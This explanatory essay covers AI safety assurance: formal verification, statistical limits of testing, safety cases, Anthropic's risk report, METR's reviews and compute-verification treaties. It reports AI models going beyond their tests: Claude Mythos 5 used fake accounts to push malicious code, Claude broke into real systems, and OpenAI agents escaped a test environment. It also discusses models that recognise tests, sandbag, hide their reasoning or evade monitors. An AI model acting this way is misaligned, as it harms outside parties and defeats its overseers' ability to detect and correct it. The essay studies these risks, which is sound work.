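The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components ran on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and withstood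 sustained attacks by expert testers (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Few other projects could devote so much work to verification.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents it as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort.

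The proofs grew out of *fuzz tests*, in which a small program feeds a library enormous numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about all inputs. Claude then wrote proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope. For each of 239 test programs, the proof establishes that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, under these conditions:

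- the input is smaller than 64 megabytes;
- the program is a single, self-contained file that does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor;
- the processor and the Linux operating system behave as the mathematical models of them describe, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below that size, so no amount of testing could have established the same thing. Still, a library that never crashes can return wrong answers, and it may contain functions that none of the test programs use. Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the code before it could prove anything, and it could not complete the proofs for some targets.

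The contrast between a few weeks and 20 person-years therefore makes the newer work look more impressive than it is. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November, is a better sign of how far AI has come. The project used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents worked on the unmodified machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, and wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

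Those 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define security. The proof checker can't verify that these are right, so a mistake in them could leave Signal insecure despite a valid proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing these descriptions and definitions. It discusses an engineer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have a model translate some of the company's code into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't prove that the remaining code was correct.

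People designed Signal and the processor it runs on and wrote specifications for how both should behave, but no comparable specification exists for a virus or for the person who reads a chatbot's answer.

### From code to conduct

Claude wrote the proofs about the 123 libraries, but nobody has a comparable proof about Claude. A government might badly want proof, for example, that a general-purpose model will not help cause a pandemic.

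The specification has to define "help". An explanation of how a virus enters human cells is useful to vaccine researchers and perhaps to an attacker, so a rule about the text alone will forbid too much or too little. A developer could ban a list of dangerous genetic sequences, which a program can check exactly, but the list would miss new pathogens and plain-English advice about growing known ones. The developer could instead count an answer as help if it raises the probability of a pandemic by more than some tiny amount compared with giving no answer. Ammann suggests specifications of roughly this form. This definition is closer to what people mean by help, but someone has to choose the amount, and applying the definition requires forecasting the answer's effects.

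Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a specification that forbids the AI from giving advice it believes to be harmful. A verifier would need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which they acknowledge is hard when the system's workings are obscure. A developer could also train a second neural network to recognise dangerous answers and write the specification in terms of its scores. The proof would then establish that every answer got a passing score, but the developer would still have to test whether the scores track danger.

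The world model has to predict whether a new virus would spread among people. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell engineered to have a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws don't supply. Biologists can make useful predictions without simulating a body atom by atom, but those predictions are estimates and are likely to be least reliable for viruses unlike any that people have studied.

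The world model must also cover what people do with the AI's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them, which avoids having to guess what a particular user intends. However, if the set includes what a skilled and determined attacker might do, almost any useful fact about viruses could contribute to a pandemic, and the verifier would have to block it. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper had to reject some harmless programs to be safe, and a gatekeeper for biology might have to reject most answers about the subject.

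Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world can be predicted well, and that a verifier could then use equally good predictions. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an AI that must get a long plan right the first time. It is weaker for the pandemic, because an attacker can try many designs and needs only one to succeed, while the verifier has to be right about every answer. A model that could accurately predict which viruses would cause a pandemic would also be dangerous to build, since an attacker could use it to choose one.

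Even if someone solved all these problems, the proof would be about a mathematical object, and the computers in the data centre might not match it. A transistor may be defective, or a manufacturer may have hidden a back door in a chip. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system sending the answers is the one in the proof, which Ammann lists among the programme's open problems. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run them on other machines without the gatekeeper, and the theorem would still be true but would give no protection there. Provably compliant hardware is meant to prevent this, but it needs its own proofs, which depend on assumptions about manufacturing and tampering. It also does nothing about the chips people already have.

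### The case for narrow guarantees

Critics of formal verification conclude from such problems that nobody will soon have strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world, least of all about the most serious threats. They point out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. NASA's engineers used formal verification to search for errors in the design of a landing computer for the Perseverance Mars rover. This ruled out certain faults in the computer's logic, but it didn't show that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer wouldn't short-circuit.

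The critics also expected AI to speed up writing proofs much sooner than modelling the world, and so far they have been right. In Google DeepMind's project, agents wrote the proofs autonomously, but the agent that wrote the specifications needed human guidance.

These objections defeat the claim about the pandemic and the broadest claims of Tegmark and Omohundro, such as the claim that a biological design can be proved safe for humans. They are much weaker against narrower claims. Proponents give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification concerns strings of letters, so verifying it doesn't require a theory of disease or a forecast of what the customer will do. The proof assumes that the machine runs the verified program and that nobody has tampered with it. An attacker could still look for an unlisted sequence or an older machine, but having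 to find either would make the attack harder.

Proofs about containment may be even more useful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first had to escape a closed test environment. If engineers prove that the software enclosing an agent has no flaws of a certain kind, the agent can't escape through such a flaw, however capable it is. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, which are what researchers find hardest to establish. But it doesn't cover a person connecting the agent to the internet by mistake.

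Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that building a world model at least forces developers to write those beliefs down. The owner of the water tank, for example, can read the model and ask whether it accounts for rain.

The largest public attempt to carry out this programme has moved towards narrow guarantees. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the £59 million effort, which David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, originally led. The plan in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

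ARIA (2025) stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI, because it expected commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. The agency later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. By May 2026, the programme focused on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, with £22 million between them, that aim to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in 2027.

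ARIA's physical projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the hypothesis that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA changed course because it now considers that hypothesis false, and its reasons had little to do with mathematics. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme has the same weakness because it needs global standards that determine what code powerful hardware will run. A developer who wants to contain an agent can now get far stronger proofs than were practical two years ago, but competitors can still run their own agents without such proofs.

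## What tests and safety cases can show

Nobody can yet prove how a general-purpose AI model will behave, so developers rely on evidence to argue that it is safe enough to use. They test what the model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and they monitor it while it works. A safety case combines the results into a single argument. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, after pausing some of its training twice that year, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before its own staff start using a model and another before release. Its earlier governance framework covered models inside the company only in some cases.

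### Abilities, conduct and monitoring

The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Capability tests can support this argument, but they more easily show what a model can do than what it can't. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 completed some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. When a model does fail a task, the failure is evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed.

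Capability tests, like alignment tests, can reveal misconduct. To measure Mythos 5's hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet, with its usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test.

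Monitoring means searching records of a model's actions for misconduct. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which one of its models had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and what it missed was minor. This is good evidence that the system can catch kinds of misconduct OpenAI already knew of, but weaker evidence that it can catch new ones.

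A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if nobody has looked closely for failures. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. A configuration error had connected it to the internet during tests that were meant to be simulations. The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the scan found no other incidents as serious. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz points out that the company discovered the break-ins only because events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

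Even after developers find a failure, they may disagree about its cause. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the configuration error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

### From evidence to a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence. One section argues that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 15. The models include Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one, called Model 2, that only Anthropic uses. The argument has four main steps:

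1. Anthropic divides the risk among misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's conduct in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations.
2. For each kind, the risk equals the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause, multiplied by the share of that harm that nothing would prevent.
3. Alignment tests, experience with earlier models and experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave support low estimates of the probability. Monitoring and security measures support low estimates of the unprevented share.
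4. This evidence is reliable only if the models can't deceive the people collecting it. Anthropic therefore claims that they probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against oversight without getting caught.

The claim about covert capabilities matters most because it affects several of the numbers at once. To take invented figures, suppose Anthropic puts the probability of some hidden misalignment at 1 percent and expects to prevent 90 percent of the harm. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of the full harm. But if the models are good at hiding, the tests may have missed the misalignment and the monitoring may miss its effects. If the probability is instead 20 percent and only 20 percent of the harm is prevented, the risk is 0.2 × 0.8, which is 160 times as large. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

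Its evidence is that the models performed poorly when testers asked them to reason without writing their reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, or disguise their actions. A model that could do these things well might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz raises this problem but thinks the claim is probably true for now, partly because of other evidence in the report.

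Mowshowitz is less persuaded that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong. The report lists eight, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or sabotaging safety research, but ruling these out does little to rule out others. The report also focuses on deliberate harm, while much of the damage in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals.

Anthropic's individual claims would support rating the risk "very low", but the company chose "low" because it was less certain than before. Its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk from earlier models "very low, but not fully negligible".

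### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, and testers try n tasks drawn independently at random from those it will face in use. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians often set this probability to 5 percent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

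If all 43 of AISI's runs had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been about 7 percent. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce about a thousand failures, which would hardly matter if they were badly written emails but might if they were attempts to sabotage a power grid.

The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that trials are independent. Three million prompts might be variations on 1,000 scenarios, and a model might respond the same way to every variation of a scenario. The testers would then have only 1,000 independent trials and a bound of 0.3 percent.

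A model may also change after the tests, when its developer retrains it or gives it new tools. The earlier tests remain useful evidence if the change is small, but the calculation no longer applies to the new version. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A test record is representative only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with blue guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use have guardrails.

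Three agents pass every test, so the 3/n rule would put each one's failure rate below 0.3 percent. The first avoids lava everywhere, the second needs the guardrails to find its way, and the third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. The second and third will go wrong in about half of the real layouts. The second isn't hiding anything, so test results can mislead even when a model isn't deceptive.

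Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this. Suppose two models respond identically to everything that can happen in a test but differently to something outside it. Any set of test results is then as probable from one model as from the other, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart, however many tests of the same kind are run.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, and a similar limit applies to every finite test. A bridge that has held a thousand lorries might collapse under the next. Engineers understand why bridges hold, so they don't expect this, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a neural network will do. The theorem also does not establish how likely a developer is to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro made one by giving a small language model ordinary additional training, but did so deliberately.

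The paper also shows that the rate at which a model takes an action can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2I), where I is the information, measured in nats, that the model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test. If they give it none, its behavior can't differ between the two. Developers can therefore learn more from tests that closely resemble real work.

Testers can catch a careless model even if their tests aren't perfectly disguised. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it guesses that it isn't in a test, and its guesses are right 56 percent of the time. It will misbehave in 44 percent of tests, so testers will catch it almost immediately.

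The greater danger is a cue that never appears in tests, such as a level of access that no tester would grant. Mowshowitz mentions situations in which a model has much to gain by misbehaving. If one real task in a thousand contains such a cue and the model misbehaves on all of those tasks, it will pass any number of tests and then fail about a million times in a billion real tasks. The cue gives the model only about 0.00035 nats of information on average, but for that amount the formula allows a difference of up to 2.6 percentage points, far too large to rule out one failure in a million.

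### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers could have more confidence about untested situations if they knew training had given a model general principles of good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such principles in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

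Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score on the test but not its behavior in separate audits. Anyone who saw only the test score might have thought this training had worked as well as the others.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments are good evidence that training can carry over to quite different situations. But developers don't yet know how to make this happen reliably, so they can't assume it has happened in a particular model.

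### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed whether the risk of catastrophe was low and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators had interviewed staff and seen other unpublished evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the 2026 review but did neither. The reviewers made small edits in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

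Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

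This verdict is somewhat reassuring for Anthropic, but only temporarily, because a safety argument that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's own tests in June had failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. METR's September 2026 assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

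METR had already raised similar doubts about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, it warned that a model's awareness of tests might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. In May, it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research was very low.

The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check most of their reasons because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in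 October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

Cotra (2026) of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them in training. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time producing evidence, and to publish it in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

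### The comparison with aviation and medicine

Defenders of this kind of evidence can reply that aviation and medicine also depend on assurance. Nobody has proved that an airliner won't crash or that a drug won't kill the next patient, but most of us are willing to fly and take medicine. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without understanding how they worked. This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid AI systems until somebody proves them safe. For ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, developers can test a model, release it gradually and correct mistakes as they appear, much as drug companies do.

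Drug trials face the same statistical limits. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below one in a thousand, and doctors keep looking for rarer problems after the drug goes on sale. Trials can also mislead researchers because the patients may differ from those who take the drug later, but a drug can't detect that it is being tested and act differently, as an AI system might.

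Aircraft engineers can establish much lower failure rates than testing alone could. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by flying, engineers would need three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Instead, they combine parts whose failure rates they know. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

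AI developers hope to do something similar by combining a model with a monitor. If the model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and the monitor misses one case in 100, then one task in a million will involve undetected misconduct. This calculation is wrong if the failures aren't independent. A model that can predict what the monitor will miss might misbehave only in those cases, so nearly all of its misconduct would go unnoticed. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, the two may also share faults.

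Mistakes in aviation and medicine are usually easier to contain as well. Regulators can ground a type of aircraft after a crash or withdraw a drug after some patients have died. They may be unable to contain an AI system that has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Regulators also see the trial data before they approve a drug, and the manufacturer can't veto their findings.

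## Checking and punishing breaches of an AI agreement

A regulator can demand a drug company's trial data because the company needs permission to sell its drugs, but no authority has similar power over every AI developer in the world. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, starts from this point and argues that governments cannot prevent the development of more capable AI and should stop planning as if they could.

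### Koonin's three obstacles

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine. But he sees three obstacles to restraining its development everywhere: the difficulty of verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI.

Verification is difficult because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a language model or forecasting the weather. Even biological weapons are easier to detect. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, large trials need human or animal subjects, and a country that vaccinated its own people before an attack would leave traces. Koonin finds no comparable ways to detect AI development.

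Self-interest matters because countries tend to sign agreements and then abandon them when the costs become visible. Koonin cites the climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris, which achieved far less than promised. An AI agreement would be harder to keep because AI also brings military power, and the temptation to cheat would grow with that power. Koonin expects that outsiders could check whether democracies were complying but not whether authoritarian states were, so the agreement would mainly restrain the countries that worry its supporters least.

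Finally, few people notice a loss when their country decides against building a nuclear weapon, but restraint on AI might mean slower drug development, lower crop yields and worse weather forecasts. Oncologists, farmers and software developers would press to end it, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely.

The arguments from self-interest and from benefits are strong objections to a permanent limit on AI, but they are weaker against a short or narrow one, because countries give up less by keeping it. The climate comparison also assumes that the harm from cheating is distant and spread across the world, whereas a government might come to fear an AI disaster at home within a few years.

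### What inspectors could see, count and seize

On verification, Koonin compares nuclear material mainly with software. Trained models and the methods for making them are indeed almost impossible to track, but the chips that run them are physical objects.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Trained models and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Satellites and air samples can reveal plants and reactors | Satellites and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not what it computes | A copy gives no outward sign |
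| Count | Inspectors keep accounts of declared uranium and plutonium | Inspectors could track chips from the few factories that make them, but millions are already in use | Anyone with a copy can make more in seconds |
| Seize | Authorities can remove material or close a plant | Authorities can remove chips or cut off their power | Taking one copy leaves the others |

Harack and colleagues build their proposals around chips because a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is much easier to find than the "bedroom" laboratory Koonin describes, even if nobody can tell from outside what it is computing. Nuclear inspection is imperfect too. Koonin notes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time.

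### How compliance verification would work

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, companies and states would confidentially declare their large groups of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared jobs took place as described;
- those jobs followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- no large data centres were left out of the declarations.

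A party that wants to cheat will choose the kind of breach that is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres. A cheat would then build a hidden data centre, so the system would have only about a 30 percent chance of catching the breach.

The search for hidden data centres would begin with the supply chain. Inspectors could track random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, checking that each chip is where its owner says it is. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find, and governments would have to use sales records, electricity use, satellite images, surprise visits and spies. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide chips under the sea, where searchers would have to look for heat, sound or visible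 traces. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough for frontier training.

Consumer graphics chips are another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI hardware, leaves them out, although Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to learn what the chips did without learning the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues would use *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It does not reveal what is in the file, but the string would no longer match if anyone changed the file later. Combined with the random checks that Baker and colleagues discuss, the procedure would go roughly like this:

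1. The developer declares a training job and hands over commitments to its code, data and intermediate results.
2. Inspectors choose some segments of the job at random.
3. The developer sends the records of those segments, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the commitments, run the segments again and compare the results.
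5. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run k of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Re-running 300 segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching the developer when 1 percent of segments are false, but only a 3 percent chance when 0.01 percent are. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large breaches than small ones. A developer might also forge records that pass a re-run, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

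Re-running declared jobs does not show whether the same chips also ran undeclared ones. Power meters could help. If the declared jobs should have kept a data centre busy for 30 days but the meters show 40 days of full use, a quarter of the computing is unexplained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a commitment to all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic.

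Inspectors also have to check the equipment itself. They can visit data centres now, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports no technical obstacle to doing so. But the visits take a lot of labour and don't show what happens between them. The most demanding kind of audit, which would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

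AI chips could also produce evidence about their own use. Some leading chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues think these existing features could quickly bring a large share of AI computing under inspection. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technology. Their caution seems justified, because the attacker could be a government that has the chips in its possession. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a chip after making it, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

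Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology and can expose any kind of breach, including a hidden data centre. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. If each person on a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would stay secret only about 8 percent of the time, and one with 20 people about 90 percent of the time. A government that threatens its scientists' families could silence them all at once, so the real chance of exposure may be much lower. Harack and colleagues would use evidence from staff to support other methods, not as the only check on an agreement.

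| Method | Available now? | Time its proponents expect | How a cheat might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Yes | None | Break the rules between visits or at an undeclared site |
| Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Yes | Little preparation | Use a small, loyal team |
| Security features already in chips | On some leading chips | Quick to introduce | Break the security features |
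| New security features in chips | No | Several years | Keep using older chips |
| Traffic recorders and power meters | Not in a tested form | Several months at best for the devices, longer to use them widely | Keep each job small, or use an undeclared site |

The times in the table come from Harack and colleagues, who in 2025 thought that states could verify rules for AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, and think people could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Both papers describe what states could build, so the time needed should be counted from when states begin building it.

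### Cheaper training, scattered chips and stolen models

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers pause while a secret project continues with 10 percent of their computing, the project would need a little over three halvings, or just over two years, to catch up. With 1 percent, it would need between six and seven halvings, or about four and a half years. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up as AI does more of the research.

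Cheaper training weakens every method in the table because inspectors have more sites to visit and more chips to track, a forbidden job is easier to hide among permitted ones, and fewer people need to know about it. Scattering the chips also makes inspection harder. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips, partly because checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computer owners.

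A thief who copies a trained model doesn't have to train one. Running the copy on a small scale may take few chips and few people, so power meters and interviews would probably fail to detect it. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or traffic recorders, might keep each copy encrypted so that only monitored chips could use it. These protections would have to be in place before the theft, because an unencrypted copy will run on any suitable hardware.

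Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can hold AI below a fixed level of ability forever. They see verification as a way to learn what the newest models can do while few people have them, so that governments have time to prepare defences before similar models spread.

### A halt backed by force

Inspectors will often find something suspicious that falls short of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. For a serious breach, the other parties could impose sanctions, cut off chip exports, withdraw military protection or, at the extreme, attack the data centre.

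The most detailed plan for using such penalties comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their treaty would start with the United States and China, which would press other countries to join. It has four main rules:

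- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Anyone who trains a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the monitoring.

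The limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. The ban on research is more unusual, but the treaty includes it because better methods reduce the computing that training requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieve today, and the treaty lets anyone train a model below 10²² operations without approval. Unless the research stopped or governments kept lowering the limits, people could legally train the models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

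Scher and colleagues propose punishing violators with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and then with unspecified "other means at their disposal". Carlsmith writes more explicitly that an agreement may need the threat of cyber or physical attack behind it. The parties might even build approved data centres where the others could easily destroy them. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start a war as terrible as the disaster the attack was meant to prevent, so the threat is least believable against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

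Monitoring research also requires governments to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and propose that governments rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Carlsmith doubts that this would reveal every secret project, and finds the surveillance needed to find them all frightening in itself. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a much greater threat to freedom. That is a good reason to accept some surveillance if the treaty works, but if it fails, the world could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

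Ending the halt could be as hard as starting it. Within one country, a developer can show a regulator its safety case in confidence. But Carlsmith points out that an international body would employ people from rival states, so each side would expect its secrets to leak to the other. Unless they solved this problem, the parties would have to share their methods with their rivals or continue the halt indefinitely.

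A long halt also delays whatever good superintelligence might do, including preventing deaths and catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the ordinary death rate at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of safety research could easily do that but is less sure about later decades. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how long the research will take. They acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to agree to their treaty.

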